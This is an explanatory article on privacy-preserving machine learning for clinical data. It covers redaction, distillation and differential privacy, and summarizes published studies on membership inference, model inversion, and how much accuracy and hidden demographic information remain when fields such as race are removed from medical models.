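# Privacy-preserving machine learning on medical data: what redaction and distillation cost in accuracy and what privacy they gain

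## What does it mean to train a clinical model without seeing sensitive data?

Privacy-preserving machine learning methods build predictive models from personal data while limiting what anyone can learn about the people the data describe. A clinical model learns from the records of earlier patients to estimate a new patient's risk of heart disease, the chance that a tumour is malignant or the right dose of a drug. Those records often contain sensitive attributes, which are facts that the patient wants withheld or the law requires to be withheld, such as a genotype, race or a psychiatric history. One way to keep such facts out of a model is redaction, which removes or masks fields in a table, or words in a text, before anyone trains or uses the model. Another is distillation, in which a teacher model learns from the sensitive data and its predictions are used to train a student model that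 never receives that data.

"Privacy" here can mean withholding a sensitive fact from a model, or preventing a model from revealing who or what was in its training data. Dosing the blood thinner warfarin can raise both concerns. According to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too little leaves a patient open to stroke while too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of a single gene, VKORC1, account for about 27% of the variation in dose, according to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, so dosing models use the genotype as an input. Suppose one patient needs a dose today and does not want to disclose her genotype. Her record was not in the training data, and she only wants the model to work without that one fact. A second patient gave all his data, including his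 genotype, to the study that supplied the model's training data years ago. He worries that somebody with access to the finished model could find out that he took part, or recover something from his record.

The first patient wants to hide an attribute, so leaving the genotype box blank helps her. The second wants to hide whether and how his record shaped the model. A blank genotype box doesn't help him, but adding noise during training can. That noise doesn't help the first patient, who still faces a form with a genotype box on it. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) call the second aim "participation privacy" in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*. They point out that presence in a training set can by itself reveal which hospital someone attended, which study they joined or what condition they may have, even if nobody sees their heart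 trace or diagnosis.

### Where to withhold the data

A hospital can redact its records before giving them to the developers, for example by deleting the genotype column or masking the names in clinical notes. De-identification is redaction that targets names, dates, addresses and other identifiers so that a record no longer points to a person. The hospital keeps the originals, but the developers and anyone who later obtains their file see only what is left. This protects the patients in the dataset. New patients also don't have to provide the deleted information, because the model was trained without it. However, the rest of the second warfarin patient's record is still used to train the model.

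A clinic can instead train on complete records and let each new patient leave fields blank when the model is used. This protects only the new patients, because the clinic and the model's operator never learn what they withheld, while the developers still see everything about the earlier patients. Most models cannot compute with a missing input, so the usual solution is imputation, which estimates the missing value from the other features. Celik, Lopez-Paz and McDaniel (2016) argue in *Patient-Driven Privacy Control through Generalized Distillation* that estimating a warfarin patient's medical history is harder than predicting the dose, and that imputation fails when the missing fact is statistically independent of the available ones. Imputation also weakens privacy when it works well, because it gives the clinic an accurate estimate of what the patient withheld.

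In distillation, a teacher model sees data that the student model does not. Engineers first used distillation to shrink large models. They train the large model, the teacher, on true outcomes, collect its predictions for the training cases, and then train a small model, the student, to match a blend of those predictions and the true outcomes. The predictions help because they carry more detail than the outcomes. A label records only that a biopsy showed cancer, while a teacher's output of 0.6 or 0.98 also shows how clear the case was. Generalized distillation gives the teacher features that the student will lack, known as privileged information. In an example from Celik and colleagues, the privileged information is an oncologist's written report, and the student receives only the biopsy image. The student can learn some of what the report contributed, and doctors can then use the student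 without a report.

Celik and colleagues apply the idea to patients who withhold features, and call the result privacy distillation. For a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who does not want to disclose a sexual assault, the clinic would use a student whose inputs leave out every feature about assault. The teacher learned from other patients who did disclose. Its owner has seen their full records, so the method protects only the new patient. Other researchers use distillation to protect the teacher's patients instead. A teacher trained on private records labels a separate, less sensitive dataset, and the student trains only on that dataset. The teacher's predictions may still pass traces of the private records to the student.

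### Three kinds of leak

Re-identification means linking a record without a name back to a person. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes the best-known medical case, in which a researcher found the records of the then governor of Massachusetts in public data on medical visits that was supposed to be anonymous. Medical images can also provide the link, even without dates or postcodes. Matching two chest X-rays of the same patient is trivial, according to work that Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) cite in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, so an X-ray with a name on it can reveal whose an unnamed one is. The problem is worse for genetic data because the entire data vector is identifying, according to *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction*.

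Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about a patient from known ones. When the attacker does this with a model's output, the attack is called model inversion. Fredrikson and colleagues used it on warfarin models. Their attacker has the model, a patient's stable dose, some background such as age, race, height and weight, and published figures on how common each genotype is. The attacker runs every candidate record that fits the known facts through the model, giving more weight to candidates that are common and whose predicted dose is close to the real one. The attacker then picks the genotype with the greatest total weight. This raised the accuracy of the guess from 36% without a model to as much as 58%.

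Whether a model's builder can be blamed for that is disputed. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a correlation between visible traits and genes holds for a whole population, including people whose data was not used to train the model, and that no builder of a useful model can prevent inferences from it. The warfarin figures mostly support this argument. Inversion was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the leak came from the general relation between gene and dose. Hiding a patient's participation would therefore have done little to stop an insurer from guessing her genotype.

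In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on people with a certain disease, learning that a neighbour's record was included reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives a similar example of a study of patients with a rare disease. The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, such as by making more confident predictions. Shokri and colleagues trained imitation models on similar data, so they knew which records each model had seen, and used these models to train another to distinguish training records from other records. On hospital discharge data from Texas, their attack was right more than 70% of the time. Deleting a sensitive column does not in principle prevent the attack, because the rest of the record may be distinctive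 enough for it to work.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has inferred a diagnosis or leaked it from a training record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A model should predict the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that person's tuberculosis was in the training data. The researchers tested a model trained on de-identified hospital records by giving it parts of those records with the sensitive diagnosis removed. One record included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations, which is a reasonable clinical inference. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department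 and left soon after. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and the researchers flagged the case for further tests. Falls are common among heavy drinkers, so the model may have inferred this diagnosis too, rather than memorized it.

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send model updates to a central server. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted. Neither method stops the finished model from leaking information about its training data. In federated learning, the updates can leak too. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022) rebuilt chest X-rays from the updates that simulated hospitals sent.

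### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee about participation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε is stricter. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues put at around one divided by the number of records. Developers usually obtain the guarantee for neural networks with DP-SGD, a form of training that limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise.

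When δ is zero, adding one patient's record to the training data can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 22,000 when ε is 10. If, without a certain patient's record, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a model that would lead an insurer to refuse her, adding the record could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 100,000 when ε is 1, but to 22% when ε is 10. The same bound applies to membership inference, so an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can reach at most 73% certainty when ε is 1, but 99.995% when ε is 10.

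The formal guarantee at ε = 10 therefore rules out very little, yet the setting is common. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, calls it moderate and reserves "strict" for values near 1. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Defenders of such values argue that real attacks may succeed far less often than the bound allows, because it describes the worst case and, as NIST notes, the analysis behind it is often not tight. This argument relies on attacks failing in tests, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

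The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients, about four each, and their guarantee for that collection covers single images. For a patient with four images, a pure guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens to ε = 4, which means the patient's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to about 55.

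Differential privacy aims to prevent only the harm that comes from taking part in a study, so it does not promise to hide attributes. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Likewise, differential privacy does not aim to stop an attacker from inferring a genotype from the general link between gene and dose. Fredrikson and colleagues did find that enough noise blocked their inversion attack, but it did so by obscuring that link, which the dosing also depends on.

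### What "accuracy" measures

All of these protections can reduce accuracy, which researchers measure in several ways that do not always change together. The most common measure for yes-or-no predictions is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; researchers score membership attacks on the same scale. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian tumours that has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% risk at which doctors often recommend advanced surgery.

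F1 depends on where the user draws such a line. It combines precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, with recall, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model can rank patients fairly well and still have a very low F1. Tonekaboni and colleagues' model predicted sensitive infectious diseases from the first 50 codes of a patient's record with an AUROC of 0.742, but its precision of 0.411 and recall of 0.018 give an F1 of about 0.03. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using F1 for clinical models because correct probabilities do not always give the best score, and because F1 does not properly weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

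Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second, which overestimates risk, would select 206. A private model that keeps its AUROC may therefore still have lost the calibration that treatment decisions depend on. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk can be well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

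For a quantity like a dose, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and correct values, regardless of direction. *Evaluation of CYP2C9- and VKORC1-based pharmacogenetic algorithm for warfarin dose in Gaza-Palestine* uses it to compare dosing models with a fixed dose of 35 mg a week. If three patients need 21, 35 and 49 mg, the fixed dose is off by 14, 0 and 14 mg, and the mean absolute error is 9.3 mg. This average can hide dangerous errors, because ten predictions that each miss by 4 mg have the same mean absolute error as nine perfect predictions and one that misses by 40 mg.

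## How much accuracy is lost when a field is removed from patient records?

Removing a field from patient records lowers accuracy only if the field contains information about the outcome that the other fields lack. Part of that loss can't be recovered with a better model or more data, and this part can be calculated with a short formula. Experiments on clinical models have usually found a very small loss on average, but errors for particular groups of patients have often changed much more, sometimes for the better.

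### The unavoidable loss

Let A be the field to remove, X all the other features, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the event and 0 otherwise. Squared error scores each prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome. For predicted risks, its average over all patients is the Brier score, and lower is better. The best prediction under this rule is the average outcome among patients with identical features. With the full record that is E[Y | X, A], and the error that remains is the variance in outcomes among patients whose records match, E[Var(Y | X, A)]. Without A, the best prediction is E[Y | X] and the remaining error is E[Var(Y | X)]. The unavoidable loss is the difference:

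E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, A)] = E[Var(E[Y | X, A] | X)].

The right-hand side comes from the law of total variance. Patients who share X differ in outcome partly because A divides them into groups with different average risks, and partly because outcomes vary within each group. Removing A increases the error by only the first part, which is the variance A explains beyond the remaining features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) uses this reasoning to measure how much each feature contributes to a model.

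Log loss, another common score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Here the unavoidable loss is the conditional mutual information between the field and the outcome:

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A) = I(Y; A | X).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the loss is the average amount that learning the field A would reduce uncertainty about the outcome once the other features X are known. It is zero exactly when A and the outcome are independent given X (*Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, 2023).

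For example, suppose two equally large groups of patients have heart attack risks of 10% and 20%, and nothing else in the records bears on the risk. A model given the group predicts 10% or 20%, and its Brier score is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.125. Without the group, a model can do no better than predict 15% for everyone, which scores 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Every prediction is now five percentage points from the patient's true risk, and the Brier score rises by the square of that error, 0.05² = 0.0025. Log loss rises from 0.413 to 0.423.

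Suppose the records still contain a proxy, such as a postcode, that indicates the right group 90% of the time. Of the patients it places in the low-risk group, nine in ten have a 10% risk and one in ten has a 20% risk, so the best prediction for them is 11%. For those it places in the high-risk group, the best prediction is 19%. The Brier score is then the average of 0.11 × 0.89 and 0.19 × 0.81, which is 0.1259, so the proxy reduces the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0009, or by 64%.

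A small loss can therefore mean that the field did not matter, or that the model can still infer it from the rest of the record, in which case removing it hides little. A Thai study of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, probably illustrates the first case. *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool* reports a C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events that occur over time) of 0.753 with race and 0.754 without. Race is presumably the same for nearly every patient in a Thai cohort, so it can add little to the prediction. It might still matter in a more mixed population.

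The average loss can also be small because only a few patients get much worse predictions. If the high-risk group in the example makes up only 5% of patients, a model without the field predicts 10.5% for everyone. The average loss falls to 0.0005, about a fifth of the loss with equal groups. But the model underestimates each high-risk patient's risk by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 5 when the groups were equal, and overestimates everyone else's by half a point.

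These formulas compare the best possible predictors, for which adding a field can't worsen any group's average squared error or log loss, because the predictor could always ignore the field. Real models learn from limited data and have restricted forms, so an extra field can make them worse. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested this on clinical prediction tasks and found that models using group attributes often fail to improve predictions for some of the groups that report them. Patients in those groups disclose a sensitive fact and get a prediction that is no more accurate, or even less accurate. Developers can check for this by training one additional model.

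### Emergency admissions and opioid treatment

There is more evidence on removing race than on removing any other field. Most of it comes from research on fairness rather than privacy, but either way the experiments measure how predictions change when a model no longer receives a field.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted, using information available on arrival. The data came from 376,211 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The inputs included age, sex, vital signs, the nurse's rating of urgency and the patient's main complaint. A second network also received race. To reduce chance differences between the networks, the researchers gave both the same starting weights and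 the same sequence of training examples, and averaged the results of 50 runs.

Removing race made almost no difference overall. The AUROC was 0.8381 without it and 0.8388 with it, and both networks classified 76.75% of visits correctly. But removing race raised sensitivity (recall), the share of admitted patients whom the network identified, from 43.2% to 53.5% for Black patients and from 38.9% to 48.9% for Hispanic patients. For White patients, sensitivity was about 65% either way.

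Adding race barely changed overall accuracy for Black patients, which rose from 78.6% to 78.8%, because two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, rose from 88.6% to 92.9%. The test data included 25,073 visits by Black patients, of which 7,113 ended in admission. These figures imply that adding race made the network miss about 735 more admissions but raise about 774 fewer false alarms, a net gain of about 39 correct predictions.

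It is not clear which network served Black patients better, because both predicted whether the hospital admitted a patient, which can differ from whether the patient needed a bed. The hospital admitted 43.4% of White patients and 28.6% of Black patients. If Black patients tended to arrive with less serious conditions, the network without race predicted too many admissions for them. If doctors sent home Black patients who should have stayed, the network with race learned to repeat the mistake. Licoppe and colleagues stress the danger of the second possibility, but their data cannot distinguish between the two. Some patients may also have refused admission or insisted on it.

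How much sensitivity changes also depends on the probability at which a network's prediction counts as an admission, and the article does not state this threshold. Adding race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. Small shifts like these change the classification only of patients near the threshold, and the number of those patients depends on where it is set. A hospital worried about missed admissions could also lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

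Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, found a similar pattern in 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. They trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early. In the most accurate type, which combines many decision trees, removing race lowered the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.688. The false positive rate, the share of patients who did not drop out early but were flagged as likely to, fell from 56.9% to 47.5% for Black patients and rose from 30.1% to 31.9% for White patients. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 27 percentage points to 16, and Wang and colleagues suggest that proxies for race may explain the remaining gap.

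The effect of removing age depended on which outcome the model predicted. For patients over 55, removing age raised the rate of false dropout warnings from 40.8% to 47.8%. But when the model predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, removing age cut the false positive rate for the same patients from 44.1% to 28.2%. A likely reason is that older patients tend to stay longer. A model given their age predicts fewer dropouts and more long stays among them, so it gives fewer false dropout warnings and more false predictions of long stays. The AUROC changed little in both cases, falling by less than 0.001 for dropout and from 0.684 to 0.677 for long stays.

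### Cancer recurrence and lung screening

Cancer and death depend less on a doctor's judgment than admission does, so they make it easier to tell whether removing race makes predictions worse. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) predicted the risk of cancer returning within three years for 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. This risk helps doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The AUROC was 0.75 whether or not the model used race and ethnicity.

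Removing race worsened calibration for Black patients. Khor and colleagues measured calibration with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be. The slope for Black patients was 1.09 with race and 1.51 without it, which means that the model without race overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients. The researchers then counted errors at a low threshold, 5% predicted risk, because they considered a missed recurrence far more harmful than an unnecessary test.

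| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. Without race, a model's predictions move closer to the overall average, so it tends to underestimate risk in the groups where recurrence is more common. The model without race missed more recurrences in those groups, but it also flagged fewer patients who did not need extra tests.

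The evidence that this harmed minority patients is weaker than it looks from the percentages. About 60 of the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the difference between 10.0% and 1.6% is about five people. For Black patients, the difference in missed recurrences is about one person. Khor and colleagues also calculated the net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against false alarms. It was slightly higher with race included for Hispanic and Asian patients, and slightly higher without it for White and Black patients.

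Using race in more elaborate ways did not help. When the researchers built a separate model for each racial group, the overall AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.73. The drop was largest for minority groups, which had the fewest training records. The formula for unavoidable loss does not account for this kind of harm from limited data.

In lung cancer screening, removing race had opposite effects on different minority groups. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* (Landy, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) examined a model that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from CT scans. People qualify for screening if the estimate is at least 16.2 days. The model combines a person's risk of dying from lung cancer with their risk of dying from any cause, because someone likely to die soon of something else gains little from early detection.

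With other risk factors held equal, African American people in the data were 48% more likely than White people to die of lung cancer, while Hispanic and Asian American people appeared to be about a third less likely. Most of the people in the training data were White, so a model without race gave everyone roughly the risk of a White person with the same history. It predicted 28% fewer lung cancer deaths than occurred among African American people, 25% more among Hispanic people, and 22% more among Asian American people. The last two figures are very uncertain because they rest on 31 and 4 deaths. Removing race barely changed calibration for White people and hardly lowered the AUROC.

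Landy and colleagues then applied the model to a national survey. Removing race reduced the number of African American people eligible for screening by 39%, or about 414,000. It increased the number by 108% among Hispanic people and 73% among Asian American people. According to the original model, the African American people who lost eligibility would have gained an average of 18.5 days of life from screening, compared with less than 14 days for the Hispanic and Asian American people who became eligible. This comparison assumes the original model is right for every group.

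The result also depended on which part of the calculation left out race. Removing race only from the estimate of death from any cause increased eligibility among African American people by 13%, because the model then predicted that they would live longer and so benefit more. Eligibility fell by 26% among Asian American people and 14% among Hispanic people, because the model now underestimated their life expectancy.

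Landy and colleagues prefer to keep race in the model but also calculate each minority patient's life expectancy as if they were White, and use whichever result gives the greater benefit from screening. This made about 138,000 more African American people eligible for screening and made nobody ineligible. The online version of the screening tool now works this way. However, this method doesn't help patients who want to withhold their race, because the calculation still requires it.

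### How often treatment decisions change

A less accurate risk estimate harms a patient only if it leads to a worse decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, examined this for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They used established models that include race to calculate what each person's risk would be under every race. They then averaged these risks, weighting each race by how common it is among people with the same other risk factors. If the original model is accurate, this average is the best prediction available without race, E[Y | X] in the formula above.

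Without race, the predictions were badly calibrated for some groups. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet 98% of people would have received the same recommendation about heart disease treatment with or without race. The figure was 97% for breast cancer recommendations and 95% for lung cancer.

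Patients whose recommendation changed were not affected much, because their risk was close to the threshold. Suppose treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease is worth one unit. Doctors recommend a statin when the risk of heart disease is above 7.5%, which implies that the downsides of treatment amount to 0.075 units. A patient with a risk of 8.5% would lose only 0.01 units on average if treatment were withheld. Across the whole population, using race added 2 units per 10,000 people for heart disease to the 388 that a model without race provided. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the three diseases.

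Removing race can leave most decisions unchanged even when one group loses a large part of its access to screening. Landy and colleagues' figure of 39% is the share of previously eligible African American people who lost eligibility. They were about 10% of all African American people aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. The net changes in the three minority groups together amount to less than 2% of everyone in the country of that age who had ever smoked.

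Including race in a risk model matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could have statins, the threshold would be a 12% risk, and many people just below it would benefit a lot from treatment. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black people, on top of 533 without it. They note that their averaging method may exaggerate the loss from removing race, because developers building a new model without it can add other risk factors to compensate.

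### Whether race should be removed

Opponents of using race argue that it is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. Their best-known example is how doctors estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how doctors raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. This raised a result of 55, which suggests chronic kidney disease, to about 64, which does not. The correction delayed diagnoses and made Black patients wait longer to qualify for a transplant.

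Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race does not correct a model that learned from biased records. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care by estimating their needs from their past use of health care. Black patients had used less care because they faced more barriers to getting it, so the algorithm enrolled fewer of them even when they were sicker.

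Supporters of using race argue that it can correct for data that are less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, about 69% of whom were Black. A family history of colorectal cancer normally signals a higher risk. In these data, it raised the odds of developing the disease within ten years by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants. Black participants were less likely to know their family history. Fewer of them reported a positive one, even though they had higher rates of the cancer, so a record with no family history was weaker evidence of low risk for them.

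A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants. Adding race raised the overall AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.613, a difference that could be due to chance. But it raised the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would probably be screened. The result held when the researchers also accounted for education, income and health insurance.

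Much of the disagreement depends on what a model predicts. The case for keeping race is strongest when the outcome is a disease or death that researchers can verify, as in the colorectal and lung cancer studies, because race can then correct real errors in the estimates. The case is weaker when the outcome is a decision that may have been biased, such as hospital admission. Zink and colleagues accept this point and add that including race can also make a model worse by leading it to fit chance patterns in the data.

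Developers can also replace race with data on some of the circumstances it stands for. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compared a breast cancer model that uses race and ethnicity with one that uses information about the patient's neighbourhood. The two were about equally well calibrated, and a model with both kinds of information had the smallest errors in most comparisons. Because the study selected participants by whether they had cancer, it can show how the models compare, but not whether their absolute risk estimates are right. The replacement may offer little privacy, since a patient's neighbourhood can be a good proxy for race.

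## Does removing a field hide it?

Removing a field hides it only if nobody can work it out from what remains. With medical data, someone often can. Models can predict a patient's race, sex or age from chest X-rays, nurses' notes and heart traces, sometimes almost perfectly. Methods for stripping this information out usually leave some of it behind.

### How to test for a leak

To test whether an attribute can still be inferred after its removal, researchers simulate an attack. They take patients whose attribute they know, withhold it from the data, and train a second model to predict it from everything else. They then test this model on patients it has not seen and check whether it does better than guessing the most common value for everyone. If 90% of patients are White, always guessing White is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy of 91% would show almost no leak. The AUROC avoids this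 problem because guessing the same value for everyone always scores 0.5.

If an attacker can predict the removed attribute from the remaining data much better than chance, those data reveal it, but a score near chance shows only that this particular attacker failed. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* treats the score of an attacker who sees all of a model's inputs as an upper bound on what the model can leak. In principle, the best possible attacker of this kind does set an upper bound, because nobody who sees only the model's output can do better. But the attacker that researchers train may be much weaker.

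Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, show that erasing an attribute can largely hide it from a linear model while a neural network can still recover it. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from embeddings of chest X-rays, which are the lists of numbers that a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) produces from the images. LEACE aims to stop any linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, from recovering an attribute. With the foundation model BiomedCLIP, erasure lowered a linear attacker's AUROC for sex from 0.893 to 0.564, close to chance. A small neural network trained on the same erased embeddings still scored 0.794. With another foundation model, RAD-DINO, the neural network scored 0.998 before erasure and 0.994 after.

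A removed field may still be recoverable even if a neural network also fails to recover it. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) cites work on language models in which protection against one nonlinear attacker did not extend to others.

### Medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, provides the best-known evidence. The researchers trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays in three American collections covering about 240,000 patients. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and between 0.96 and 0.98 when they tested networks on images from a different collection. Other networks identified race from chest CT scans (0.96) and neck X-rays (0.92). Radiologists cannot do this by looking at the images.

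The researchers then looked for an ordinary proxy that could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to remove differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher. The information was spread across the image. A network given only one ninth of the image, taken from the upper two-thirds, could still distinguish White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

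Researchers disagree about where this information comes from. Banerjee and colleagues argue that differences in equipment and procedure cannot fully explain it, partly because the networks also worked at other hospitals. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how sets of medical images differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors such as how staff took the image. Hospitals could standardize their procedures without losing clinical information, but if anatomy or disease reveals race, removing the signal might also remove something doctors need.

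Models can also predict demographic attributes from tissue slides, with accuracy that varies by organ. Chen, Verma and colleagues analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in New York (*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, 2026). The average AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. Results ranged from near-perfect for sex in stomach tissue (0.970) to barely better than chance for race in pancreatic tissue (0.526).

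Some of this information probably comes from diagnoses, because some diseases are more common in certain demographic groups. When Chen and colleagues trained their models on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUROC for predicting sex from stomach tissue fell to 0.865, and the AUROC for predicting race from skin fell from 0.793 to 0.728. The different training procedure may have caused part of the fall.

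Chen and colleagues also note that predicting an attribute from an image does not prove that a clinical model uses it. Banerjee and colleagues had taken a network trained only to detect disease, frozen it, and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86, so the frozen network contained information about race. But earlier studies described in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found that models for a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose the disease had added little reliance on race, if any. Whether the diagnostic model uses race makes no difference to a patient who wants to hide hers, because anyone who obtains the image can train another model to predict it.

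### Clinical notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Write It Like You See It*, using nurses' notes about 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words that stated a patient's race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names, which could serve as proxies for race. Models could still distinguish Black from White patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Better de-identification software would not solve this problem, because the remaining information about race is in ordinary clinical language rather than in identifiers the software missed.

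Some words in the nurses' notes reveal race because they name conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure. Other words may reflect differences in care. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness strongly predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUROC in Boston to 0.73, which means weaker clues held much of the information about race.

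Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from ten of the Boston notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model would also have scored about 50% on these notes, because the researchers had chosen four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The doctors' score is therefore only limited evidence of a gap between doctors and models.

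In a simulation, the researchers showed how hidden information about race can affect treatment. They gave a made-up condition to half of the patients of each race, then assigned treatment for it more often to White patients. A model trained on these decisions, using notes without explicit mentions of race, learned part of the bias. It recommended treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients when the gap in the training decisions was 10 points, and nearly 10 points less often when the gap was 30.

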